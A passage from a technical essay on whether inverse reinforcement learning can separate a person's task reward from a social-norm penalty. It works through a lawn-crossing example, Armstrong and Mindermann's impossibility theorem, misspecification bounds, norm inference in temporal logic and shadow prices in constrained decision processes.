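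Predictions about the walker that need only the sum of task reward and penalty are the same under every split. If the park raises her expected penalty by 1, the log-odds fall to −2 and she crosses on 12 per cent of mornings, whichever split is true. If the park instead doubles her current expected penalty, the prediction is 2 per cent under (2, −3), 27 per cent under (−1, 0) and 12 per cent under (0, −1).

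### What a standard algorithm returns

A standard algorithm fits one function and calls it the reward. Applied to the lawn, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning adjusts a single number $\theta$, the reward for crossing, until the predicted frequency of crossing matches the observed one:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}} = 0.27, \qquad \theta \approx -1.$$

If someone then reads $\theta$ as the task reward, the split is (−1, 0). The penalty is zero because the model has no term for it, not because of evidence in the data. Leaving the term out amounts to choosing $d=p$ in the proof, so the fitted reward absorbs the whole penalty.

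The estimate of −1 is correct for the total reward. But the walker values crossing at 2, so it is a mistake to conclude from the estimate that she would rather not cross. A larger network or a longer record would bring the estimate closer to −1, and the model would predict well if tested on new walks in the same park.

Adding a penalty term to the model isn't enough to fix this, because every pair of numbers that sums to −1 then fits equally well. The algorithm's answer therefore depends on details that have nothing to do with the walker. For example, gradient descent that starts both numbers at zero and uses the same step size for each will stop at −0.5 and −0.5, because both numbers receive identical updates.

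### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a broader result about people who may plan badly. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. The observer knows her policy and surroundings perfectly and wants to find the planner and reward that produced the policy.

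The theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. A planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy proves this. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. Someone who never steps on the lawn might love being on it but plan so badly that she never gets there. Watching her in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since her planning may be flawed there too.

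This matters for anyone who wants to act on her behalf. A helper's regret is how far its policy falls short of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the helper follows, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The helper can't exclude that reward, because her behaviour rules out no reward.

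Results like this usually lose their force once one prefers simple hypotheses to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this one doesn't. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a planner and a reward, and they point to three absurd pairs that fit any policy:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
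- an anti-greedy planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Applying the true planner to the true reward gives the policy in one step, and a short program can build each of these absurd pairs from the policy. A program for the true pair therefore needs only a few more lines to produce an absurd one, so the absurd pairs are never much more complex than the true pair. Negating the reward and having the planner negate it back also produces the same behaviour with the opposite reward, using a program of almost the same length.

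They conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. In support, they note that a full account of human biases would need a lot of numerical detail, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate, and why it seems to change what they pay for wine by less. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

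These points show that the true pair is complicated, but the conjecture holds only if that pair is more complicated than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. If people's brains do something like applying a planner to a reward, that program might contain the true pair, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer. In that case, a preference for simplicity would favour the true pair, though perhaps only by a few bits, and observing more behaviour would not increase the margin.

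### What carries over to norms

The theorem is about irrational planners, but a walker who avoids a fine may be planning perfectly well. The theorem therefore doesn't prove anything about norm penalties, and the analogy needs its own argument. The "normative assumptions" that Armstrong and Mindermann call for are assumptions about what people want and how rational they are, not about social norms.

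In both problems, two hidden things combine to produce one observable thing, and almost any guess about one can be made to fit by adjusting the other. For norms, a guess $r$ about the task reward is made to fit by setting the penalty to $p=R-r$, where $R$ is the total reward. To get a unique answer, an observer needs an assumption that she can't get from the behaviour.

The problem with norms is milder. If the observer can assume that the walker is soft-optimal, the observer can infer a good deal about the total reward from her behaviour, and only the split remains unknown. Reversing the sign of the task reward doesn't work either, because a task reward of −2 for crossing would need a "penalty" of +1 to give the observed total of −1, and the definition excludes rewards for breaking the rule. A result like Armstrong and Mindermann's about regret therefore doesn't follow automatically.

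One of their examples, a poker hand, is closer to the case of norms because it depends on the player's beliefs. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confident play that he is ahead. She would call with either motive, even though the two are exact opposites.

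A norm penalty depends on a belief in the same way. The walker's expected penalty of 3 could be a one-in-ten chance of losing 30 or an even chance of losing 6, so even an observer who knew the expected penalty wouldn't know how strictly she thinks the park enforces its rule. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in practice one would watch Alice when she knows Bob's hand. Similarly, one would watch the walker when she knows nobody will fine her.

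### Whether a short description favours the true split

Choosing the simplest split does not reliably recover the true one, even though a norm is often a short rule. Part of Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning about simplicity carries over directly. Adding one line to the shortest program that outputs the true $r$ and $p$, so that it sums them and outputs $R$ and zero instead, gives a program for the split in which the reward absorbs the whole penalty. By this measure, the true split can be simpler than the absorbed one by at most a small fixed amount. The absorbed split can easily be the simpler of the two, as with the single lawn, where (2, −3) takes two numbers to write down and (−1, 0) takes one.

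This hope is most plausible when the norm is simple to state. Suppose the observer sees the walker at many lawns with different detours, that each minute saved is worth 1 to the walker, and that she expects a penalty of 3 for crossing any lawn. The total reward for crossing is then the number of minutes saved minus 3. The shortest description of this reward has one clause about time and one about grass, which closely resemble a task reward and a norm.

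Simplicity counts against splitting the total into a task reward of minutes plus 5 and a penalty of 8, because that split needs an extra number. But it doesn't show whether the clause about grass describes a fine or wet shoes, because moving the clause from the penalty to the task reward doesn't make the description longer.

The rule might also have no obvious connection to anything a person would want. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) distinguishes important rules from silly ones, which do nobody any direct good. If everyone in the park takes off their hat before stepping on the grass, most observers would guess, probably correctly, that this is a norm. But the explanation "she dislikes wearing a hat on grass" is as short as "she expects a penalty for wearing a hat on grass". The guess relies on knowing that people seldom care about such things for their own sake.

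The paper's simulations give some reason to expect silly rules in real societies. Groups with many silly rules that imposed a small enough burden kept more of their members, and were less likely to collapse, after a sudden, unfounded change in beliefs about how many people punish violations. An observer can reasonably use this evidence about societies, but she didn't get it from the walker's behaviour or from the length of a description.

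Other norms are hard to state. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* calls a norm implicit if people have no standard way to put it into words but can judge whether someone has broken it, and typically agree. Amin and colleagues mention courtesy towards pedestrians and other vehicles, which is often difficult to describe explicitly. In the park, such a norm might govern how far from strangers to sit on the grass, which could depend on how crowded it is, who has children with them and where the shade falls. The true split then has a short task reward, such as wanting to sit in the sun, and a very long penalty. The absorbed split moves all that detail into the task reward, and the total length is about the same.

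A researcher could break the tie by counting only the length of the task reward. This would move the rule about distance into the penalty, where it belongs, but it could also move a person's private dislike of one bench there and treat that dislike as a norm. Counting only the length of the penalty would instead leave the whole implicit norm in the task reward. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help, because each absurd pair has one part that is as simple as possible. Preferences for shorter rewards or penalties may still be useful in working algorithms, but they contribute the researcher's own opinion about what wants and norms are like.

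In everyday life, people can tell wants from norms and usually agree about which is which. The essay *practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* attributes our success at inferring one another's preferences to shared assumptions. Its example is clickbait, which is roughly something a person is likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. Programmers who label clickbait can't tell from the clicks what users ultimately want to see, so they rely on their own sense of what people want, which mostly matches the users'. Likewise, someone who grew up with a cafeteria's rules can be fairly confident that a diner returns her tray out of politeness, while a foreign visitor watching her has less basis for thinking so.

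## Sanctions the observer does not see or cannot represent

So far the observer has seen only whether the walker crosses the lawn or goes round it. A real park also has inspectors and tickets, and whether the observer's model includes them strongly affects where a learning algorithm puts the penalty.

Take the walker who saves time worth 2 by crossing and expects a penalty of 3. Suppose the penalty comes from a one-in-ten chance of a fine that would cost her 30:

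$$p = -q\,c = -0.1\times 30 = -3.$$

If she has the odds right, the chance $q$ is a property of the park, and only the cost $c$ reflects how much she minds losing the money. Ideally, an observer would leave $q$ in the environment and put only $c$ in the reward.

### Fines in the model

Suppose the observer's model has two ways for a crossing to end, "fined" with probability $q = 0.1$ and "not fined" with probability 0.9. The reward can then depend on the ending. One reward that fits gives the walker 2 for crossing and −30 for a fine. Crossing is then worth −1 on average, so she crosses on 27 per cent of mornings, as observed. If the park dismisses its inspectors, the observer sets $q$ to zero, keeps the reward unchanged and correctly predicts that she will cross on 88 per cent of mornings.

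The algorithm can attribute the loss to the fine, but it doesn't have to if it has data from only one lawn. If $b$ is the reward for crossing, her behaviour determines only that $b-0.1c=-1$. The pair $b=-1$, $c=0$ fits just as well and puts the whole penalty into $b$. To choose between the pairs, the observer needs more information, such as the cost of the fine or data from a lawn where the chance of a fine is different.

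The model's probabilities must also match the walker's beliefs. Suppose she thinks the chance of a fine is one in five, and a fine would cost her only 15. Her expected penalty is still 3, but an observer who uses the true chance of one in ten will infer that a fine costs her 30. The observer will still correctly predict how often she crosses in a park without fines. But if the park publishes the true odds, the observer will predict no change, while her expected penalty will fall to 1.5 and she will cross on 62 per cent of mornings.

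### Fines missing from the model

Many sanctions happen where the observer isn't looking. The ticket comes by post, or a neighbour says something unpleasant a week later. In the observer's model, crossing the lawn then leads only to the far side. The walker still behaves as if crossing were worth −1, so the algorithm assigns that −1 to the act of crossing. If the reward can depend only on where she is, the algorithm assigns a loss to the lawn itself, which makes it look as if she dislikes being on the grass.

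Either way, the inferred reward includes the penalty, so the observer cannot adjust for a change in enforcement. If the park halves its patrols, the chance of a fine falls to 5 per cent and the expected penalty to 1.5. The walker will cross on 62 per cent of mornings, but the observer still predicts 27 per cent because the model has no $q$ to change.

### Threats that nobody tests

A threat that deters most violations is rarely carried out, so it leaves very little evidence. The table varies the chance of a fine while keeping the fine at 30 and the value of the shortcut at 2.

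| Chance of a fine | Norm penalty | Mornings on which she crosses | Expected fines in 10,000 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 88% | 0 |
| 1% | −0.3 | 85% | 85 |
| 10% | −3 | 27% | 269 |
| 20% | −6 | 1.8% | 36 |
| 50% | −15 | 0.0002% | 0.01 |

Fines are most common when enforcement is moderate. A record with no fines fits both a park with no rule and a park with a rule so well enforced that nobody breaks it. An observer can distinguish the two parks by whether the walker crosses the grass, but can't learn from this why she stays off it in the second. As enforcement increases, an optimal walker abruptly stops crossing once the chance of a fine exceeds about 7 per cent, because the expected penalty is then larger than 2.

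Adding a "fined" state to the model doesn't help much here, because an observer who estimates the transitions from the walker's own record has never seen a crossing and can't estimate how often one leads to a fine. If she assumes that crossing leads only to the far side, the algorithm will assign the loss to crossing itself, as it does when the model has no fined state.

She can't learn the size of the loss either. From seeing no crossings in ten thousand mornings, she can infer only that the crossing rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000, which would put the total reward for crossing below about −8. The true figure in the last row is −13, but −9 or −500 would also fit what she saw.

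The observer needs outside knowledge of the threat, for example from a sign at the gate, the text of the by-law, or the sight of someone else getting a ticket. Much of the theory of inverse reinforcement learning assumes this knowledge by giving the observer the correct transitions for every action, including those the agent never takes.

### How far a wrong model can mislead

Leaving fines out of the model is a mistake about the environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how much harm such mistakes can do. It represents a behavioural model as a function $f$ from rewards to policies. The transitions and the discount factor are built into $f$, so a mistake about either is a mistake about $f$. The observer assumes $f$, but the agent behaves according to a different function $g$. The observer therefore sees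 the policy $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, and infers a reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$.

They call $f$ *$\epsilon$-robust* to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

- Whenever $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most $\epsilon$. The learned reward is then never further than $\epsilon$ from the true one.
- The same holds whenever $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, so the observer would also be safe if her model were correct.
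- Every policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too. Otherwise she might see behaviour that her model rules out.
- The functions $f$ and $g$ actually differ.

Ordinary distance is a poor way to compare rewards, because a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a measure called STARC. For each reward, it considers all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping or by how an action's average reward is divided among the possible next states, picks the smallest, and scales it to length one. The STARC distance between two rewards is half the ordinary distance between their scaled versions. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for almost any two rewards picked at random. A small distance guarantees that someone who optimises one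 reward loses little as measured by the other.

In the lawn example, the task reward for crossing is 2 and the total reward is −1, so the two rewards rank crossing and going round in opposite orders, and their distance is 1. With a penalty of 1.5 instead of 3, the total would be 0.5 and the distance 0.

Some mistakes do no harm by this measure. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who assumes the wrong noise level $\beta$ still learns a reward that ranks all policies correctly, whether she models the agent as Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal. With the Boltzmann-rational model, she also infers the right optimal policies from any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The assumption that the agent is perfectly optimal is not robust to any error.

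Other mistakes leave the observer with no useful guarantee, however small they are:

| What is slightly wrong | Condition on the behavioural model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The transitions, even for a single action in a single state | Only an action's average reward matters, not how it divides among next states | No guarantee for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5 |
| The discount factor | Potential shaping doesn't change the policy, and actions affect what happens next | No guarantee for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5 |
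| The observed policy | The policy changes continuously with the reward | No guarantee for any $\epsilon$ below 1 |

The optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models all meet the conditions in the first two rows, and the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models also meet the condition in the third. Skalse and Abate had suggested in the earlier paper that nearly correct transitions would presumably give similar optimal policies. The later theorems show that this can fail in the worst case.

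An example with fines shows how this happens. It follows the same steps as one in their appendix. Let $u$ be the walker's reward for a crossing without a fine and $v$ her reward for a crossing with one. The true values are $u=2$ and $v=-28$, and the true chance of a fine is 10 per cent. The observer thinks it is 11 per cent, so she accepts any pair with

$$0.89\,u+0.11\,v=-1.$$

The pair $u=2$, $v=-25.3$ satisfies this and is close to the truth. At the real odds it makes crossing worth −0.73, and the correct value is −1. But $u=1000$, $v=-8100$ also satisfies it, and at the real odds makes crossing worth $900-810=90$. An error of one percentage point in the odds can therefore lead the observer to infer that a walker who avoids the lawn would gain by crossing it.

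The second pair is implausible, though. If the observer assumes that every outcome is worth between −30 and 30, every pair that fits makes crossing worth between −1.35 and −0.67 at the real odds. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards may remove some of their negative results, as long as the true reward isn't excluded. So the theorems are a good reason not to trust a learned reward merely because the model is nearly right, but they don't show that a sensible algorithm will usually infer a badly wrong reward.

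Other results are more encouraging. Skalse and Abate report that Chan, Critch and Dragan found large errors in experiments with wrong behavioural models, but also found that the errors shrank as the models improved. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers transitions estimated from the expert's own steps. It proves that for every reward that fits the true problem, some reward that fits the estimated problem is nearby. Apart from a term for actions that the expert never takes but the estimated policy does, the gap is at most

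$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big|V(s')\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big|,$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimate. If a fine is worth −30 and the other ending is worth 0, an error of one percentage point adds at most 0.3 to the gap. This doesn't contradict the worst-case theorems, because an algorithm may not pick the nearby reward. The bound is also little use for a threat that nobody tests: if the walker never crosses, the estimate of what follows a crossing could be almost anything.

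*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the expert is soft-optimal and that a reward close to the true one would explain its behaviour. Under these assumptions, it concludes that the learned reward transfers to new transitions as well as the expert does, apart from the usual estimation error. If fear of a fine has already pulled the expert's behaviour far from what the task reward alone would produce, the learned reward will reproduce that gap.

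An observer who wants the task reward assumes that the walker's policy is $f(r)$, when it is really $f(r+p)$, and so absorbs the penalty into the inferred reward. This does little damage if the penalty is small enough. For Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents, Skalse and Abate prove that $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to $g$ exactly when $g$ is equivalent to applying $f$ to an altered reward that is always within $\epsilon$ of the original. Here the altered reward is $r+p$. Their formula implies that its distance from $r$ stays below 0.1 if the penalty is at most about a fifth of the size of the task reward, measured after removing potential shaping and similar transformations. No guarantee covers every possible task reward, because some shortcuts are worth less than the penalty. For example, a shortcut worth 1.5 with a penalty of 3 gives a total of −1.5, the exact opposite of the task reward.

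An observer who leaves fines out altogether makes a substantial error, because she treats the probability of a fine as zero when it is $q$. If her model lacks a "fined" state, the theorems don't strictly apply, since they assume that she has the right set of states. But if she has the total reward right, she at least knows the direction of the error, because a penalty is never positive.

### Norms that depend on the past

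Some norms depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the park lets people cross the lawn if they have bought a day pass at the gate, and the observer's model records where the walker is but not whether she bought one. With a pass she crosses on 88 per cent of mornings, and without one on 27 per cent. If she has a pass half the time, the observer sees her cross on 57 per cent of mornings and infers a reward of about 0.3, a slight liking for the shortcut that she doesn't have on any morning.

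Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested a norm like this with a simulated care robot. The robot should care for a patient if the patient's last signal gave consent, and stop if it withdrew consent. The state records whether the robot gave care on the previous step, whether the patient is giving consent now, and whether the patient is withdrawing it now. Each signal arrives with probability 0.1 on any step, and the two never arrive together, so on about 80 per cent of steps there is no signal and the robot has to go by an earlier one.

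In each of 500 trials, a planner that knew the norm demonstrated the right behaviour in 30 trajectories of 30 steps. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm from the BURLAP library then fitted a reward with one feature for each of the six possible states. The resulting policy was run for another 30 such trajectories. In every trial, it chose the wrong action in 30 to 70 per cent of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the patient wanted.

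Kasenberg and colleagues blame missing memory, because the right action depends on the last signal, which the current state usually doesn't contain. That explanation isn't quite right for this experiment, because the state does contain the robot's own previous action, and a robot that has obeyed the norm so far can use that action as a memory of the signal. Once the first signal has arrived, the robot only has to repeat its previous action until a new signal comes. This policy depends only on the current state, so a reward for each pair of state and action could produce it.

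The six features seem a better explanation. If the reward is one number per state, the robot's choice affects only whether the next state records care, and the signals arrive with the same probabilities whatever it does, so the advantage of giving care is the same in all six states. An optimal robot will always give care, never give it, or do equally well either way. Consent and withdrawal are equally likely, so a robot that always does the same thing is wrong about half the time, which fits the reported range.

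Even so, the general worry about memory remains. It would apply in full if the state left out the previous action. It would also apply to a human carer who sometimes slips, because after a slip her last action no longer matches the patient's last signal.

### Writing the norm in temporal logic

The researchers' alternative, which they call *norm inference*, looks for a rule instead of a reward. It writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In this language $\mathbf{G}$ means "now and always", $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step", and $A\,\mathbf{U}\,B$ means that $B$ eventually happens and $A$ holds until then. The consent norm is

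$$\mathbf{G}\big[(\text{given}\to(\mathbf{X}\,\text{care})\,\mathbf{U}\,\text{withdrawn})\ \wedge\ (\text{withdrawn}\to(\neg\mathbf{X}\,\text{care})\,\mathbf{U}\,\text{given})\big].$$

The formula includes "next step" because the state records care one step after the robot gives it. A standard procedure turns any such formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that stores just enough history to check the rule. For this norm, it mainly has to store the last signal. Adding the automaton's memory to the original state gives a larger decision process, in which the best action again depends only on the current state.

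The method scores a candidate rule by how badly the observed behaviour breaks it. It counts the fewest steps that must be deleted for the remaining sequence to obey the rule, giving later steps less weight. It then subtracts the corresponding count for random behaviour, so a rule that anyone would satisfy by accident gets no credit. A genetic algorithm searches for short rules with low scores.

The comparison with inverse reinforcement learning is incomplete, because Kasenberg and colleagues report no run in which norm inference found the consent rule. They argue that it could in principle, since the language can express the rule, but they say that the search would take a long time for a rule this complex.

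Kasenberg and colleagues ran norm inference where no norm existed. In 50 trials, an agent moved around a four-by-four grid to maximise random rewards attached to the cells, and the method described its behaviour with rules. In many trials, an agent that followed those rules earned nearly as much as the original. Kasenberg and colleagues count this in the method's favour, since a rule can predict behaviour well even if the agent has no rule in mind. For someone who wants to separate task rewards from norms, though, this is the reverse of an inferred reward absorbing a norm penalty. The method recorded what the agent wanted as norms, and did so just as successfully.

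Kasenberg and colleagues argue that designers generally won't know what to add to the state, even though in the care-robot experiment they could have added the patient's current wishes. Knowing which parts of the past matter to a norm, they say, is nearly the same as knowing the norm. Adding the entire past wouldn't work, because the agent would never be in the same state twice. The remaining option is to learn what to remember along with the reward, and they point out that norm inference already does this. They concede that other methods, such as recurrent neural networks, could do it too, although people would find the result harder to interpret.

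The first part of this reply is too strong. A designer could have the state store the latest signal of each kind without knowing whether consent requires care or forbids it, and the demonstrations would show which. Norm inference needs similar help, as the researchers admit, because someone must first supply "consent given" and "consent withdrawn" as facts that a rule can mention. Their argument is stronger for norms that depend on history nobody would think to store, such as a favour a neighbour did last winter.

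The study dates from 2018 and tested a simple algorithm. The theory of misspecification doesn't make up for these limits, because Skalse and Abate leave environments with hidden states or relevant history to future work. A better memory would let the observer represent the norm, but not separate the penalty from the task reward.

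## When the norm is a limit rather than a price

Some norms set a limit instead of a price. Suppose the park protects the grass by letting each visitor cross on at most three mornings in four, and a conscientious visitor treats this as a quota that she can't pay to exceed. Her behaviour still may not reveal her task reward accurately, even though nobody charges her for crossing. A suitable fine could produce exactly the same behaviour, and the quota can also hide how much she wants to cross.

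### Constrained decision processes

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost function $\psi(s,a)$ and a limit $B$ to an ordinary Markov decision process. The cost function gives how much each act counts towards the norm, and the limit caps the expected total. The agent picks the best policy within the limit.

It helps to multiply the occupancy measure by $1-\gamma$, so that its entries sum to one and each entry is a share of the agent's discounted time. Call the result $\mu$. The agent's problem is then

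$$\max_{\mu}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\mu(s,a) - f(\mu) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{s,a}\psi(s,a)\mu(s,a)\le B,$$

where $\mu$ ranges over everything that some policy can produce. The function $f$ is a *regulariser*, a convex term that discourages extreme behaviour. For a soft-optimal agent it is minus $\beta$ times the average entropy of her choices, and for an optimal agent it is zero.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the constraint hard if the limit is zero and soft if it is positive. Most everyday prohibitions are hard, since they apply to every act. A soft limit applies only to an expected total, so a visitor who decides at random each morning, with a three-in-four chance of crossing, obeys the quota even if she crosses twenty mornings in a row. A soft limit is therefore a slightly odd model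 of a social rule, though a reasonable one for quotas and allowances.

### From a limit to a price

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price $\xi\ge 0$ to the cost and drop the limit. This gives the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\mu,\xi)=\sum r\mu - f(\mu)+\xi\Big(B-\sum\psi\mu\Big)=\sum (r-\xi\psi)\mu-f(\mu)+\xi B.$$

In the first form, the agent gains $\xi$ for each unit of her allowance she leaves unused and loses $\xi$ for each unit by which she exceeds it. In the second, the last term doesn't depend on what she does, and the rest is the objective of an unconstrained agent with reward $r-\xi\psi$.

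A policy within the limit scores at least as well on the Lagrangian as on the original objective. The maximum of the Lagrangian is therefore never below the constrained optimum, which we can call $P^*$. Under a condition given below, some price $\xi^*$ brings the two exactly together. If $\mu^*$ is the constrained agent's behaviour, then at that price

$$P^*=\max_\mu L(\mu,\xi^*)\ \ge\ L(\mu^*,\xi^*)=P^*+\xi^*\Big(B-\sum\psi\mu^*\Big)\ \ge\ P^*.$$

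The chain begins and ends with the same number, so both inequalities must be equalities. Hence $\mu^*$ maximises the Lagrangian, and the constrained agent's behaviour is also optimal for an unconstrained agent with reward $r-\xi^*\psi$. The same argument for the Lagrangian appears in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The multiplier $\xi^*$ must also be zero unless the agent reaches the limit.

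This $\xi^*$ is the *shadow price* of the norm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the rate at which the best achievable value would improve if the limit were relaxed. The term $-\xi^*\psi$ replaces the norm penalty $p$ in the earlier equation, but nobody imposes it and the agent needn't expect any loss.

### When the two agents match exactly

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023, Proposition 3.4) state two conditions under which the constrained agent has the same optimal behaviour as the unconstrained agent with reward $r-\xi^*\psi$.

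The first is strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition: some policy takes every action in every state at least occasionally and still stays strictly below the limit. This guarantees that a suitable price exists. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves the same guarantee from a version of the condition. How much room the limit leaves also affects how high the price can go. For an agent without an entropy bonus whose rewards lie between zero and one, *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) shows that

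$$\xi^*\le\frac{1}{\zeta(1-\gamma)},$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the limit, measured in total discounted cost. At the shadow price, the most cautious policy earns $\xi^*\zeta$ for its unused allowance. This can't exceed the reward she would give up by adopting that policy, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. As the margin shrinks to nothing, the bound goes to infinity.

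The second condition is that the regulariser is strictly convex, so each problem has only one best behaviour. The entropy bonus meets this condition. Without it, the constrained agent's behaviour is still among the best for the unconstrained agent, but many other behaviours may be equally good.

Suppose crossing is worth 2 to an optimal walker and going round is worth 0. Under the quota, she crosses on exactly three quarters of mornings, the most the park allows. No fine has this effect. If the fine for each crossing is less than 2, she always crosses, and if it is more than 2, she never does. If it is exactly 2, crossing every morning is as good to her as keeping to the quota. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's counterexample is the same, except that the task reward and shadow price are both 1.

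An observer who assumes that the walker is optimal and free of limits must conclude that she values crossing and going round equally, since she sometimes does each. The inferred reward is therefore constant and misses her preference, which is worth 2.

A complete ban reverses the pattern. For the optimal walker, any fine above 2 reproduces a ban exactly, but no finite fine does so for a soft-optimal walker, because she occasionally takes every available action. With $\beta=1$, the shadow price is about 4.2 if the park lets her cross on 10 per cent of mornings, 6.6 at 1 per cent and 8.9 at 0.1 per cent, and it grows without bound as the allowance approaches zero. Strict feasibility fails for a ban because no walker can cross on fewer than zero mornings.

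### A limit that hides a preference

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Example 4.4 is the same case as the soft-optimal walker with the quota. A soft-optimal agent with $\beta=1$ chooses between two actions with task rewards of 0 and 2, and may take the second at most three quarters of the time. There is only one state, so future consequences play no part.

If she crosses with probability $q$, her objective is $2q$ plus the entropy of her choice. The objective rises until $q=0.88$ and then falls. The park allows at most 0.75, where the objective is still rising, so she crosses on 75 per cent of mornings and goes round on the rest.

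An observer who knows nothing of the quota infers the difference in reward from her log-odds:

$$\log\frac{0.75}{0.25}=\log 3\approx 1.10.$$

The true difference is 2, and the missing 0.90 is the quota's shadow price. A walker with no quota but a penalty of 0.90 per crossing would behave identically. Raising the quota from 75 to 76 per cent would increase the best value the constrained walker can achieve by about 0.009, which is again roughly 0.9 per unit.

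A standard algorithm therefore counts a penalty of 0.90 as part of the task reward, although the walker never expected to lose 0.90 by crossing. Telling the observer about the quota prevents this mistake but doesn't recover the 2. The table shows how walkers with different task rewards behave under the same quota.

| Task reward for crossing | Crosses without the quota | Crosses with it | Shadow price |
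|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 99% | 75% | 3.90 |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 75% | 48.90 |

Walkers who want to cross more often than the park allows all cross exactly as often as it allows. If an observer sees a rate of 75 per cent and knows the quota, she can conclude that crossing is worth at least 1.10, but she can't set an upper bound on its value. The shadow price also varies between walkers under the same rule, so it isn't a property of the norm alone.

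### All the rewards that fit

Theorem 4.5 in the same paper describes the whole set of task rewards consistent with a given behaviour when the limits are known. Under strict feasibility, a behaviour $\mu$ within the limits is optimal for $r$ exactly when

$$r\in\partial f(\mu)+\mathcal U+\mathcal C(\mu)+\mathcal E(\mu).$$

The plus signs mean that one takes an element from each set and adds them up.

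- $\partial f(\mu)$ contains the regulariser's gradient (or its subgradients, where the regulariser has a kink). For a soft-optimal agent with more than one state, the gradient is $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$.
- $\mathcal U$ contains all the potential-shaping terms.
- $\mathcal C(\mu)$ contains every sum of non-negative multiples of the cost functions of the *binding* norms, those whose limits the agent exactly reaches.
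- $\mathcal E(\mu)$ allows any reduction in the reward for actions that the agent never takes. It contributes nothing for a soft-optimal agent, who takes them all.

For a soft-optimal agent, the theorem extends the reward formula from the unconstrained case by one term:

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+\sum_{i\ \text{binding}}\xi_i\,\psi_i(s,a),\qquad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

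The observer may choose any numbers $v(s)$, as before, and now also any non-negative $\xi_i$.

The reason is geometric. If a behaviour is the best one allowed, no small permitted change can improve it. The task reward minus the regulariser's gradient gives the direction in which the agent would gain fastest, so no permitted change can have a positive component in that direction. Shaping terms meet this condition with either sign, because they change the value of every policy by the same amount. The cost function of a binding norm meets it only with a positive sign, because the agent would then gain by incurring more of that cost, which the limit prevents. With a negative sign, she would gain by incurring less, which she is free to do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the same geometry for an optimal agent without norms.

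The requirement that probabilities be non-negative is also a limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the entropy bonus with a squared penalty on $\mu$ and remove the quota. An agent with task rewards of 0 and 2 then always takes the second action, and lowering the reward for the first doesn't change her behaviour, because she already takes that action with probability zero. Cao and colleagues' result that behaviour determines the reward up to shaping therefore depends on the entropy bonus, and it fails even for soft-optimal agents once a norm binds.

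In the two-state park with a path and a lawn, suppose a rule caps the share of time for which the walker chooses the lawn, and she uses her full allowance. If $V(\text{lawn})=-4$, an unconstrained learner infers rewards of −0.30 for stepping onto the lawn and −3.61 for staying there. The true task rewards could be higher than these by any amount, provided it is the same for both. Adding 4 gives 3.70 and 0.39, which would mean that she likes the grass and the rule keeps her from choosing it more often.

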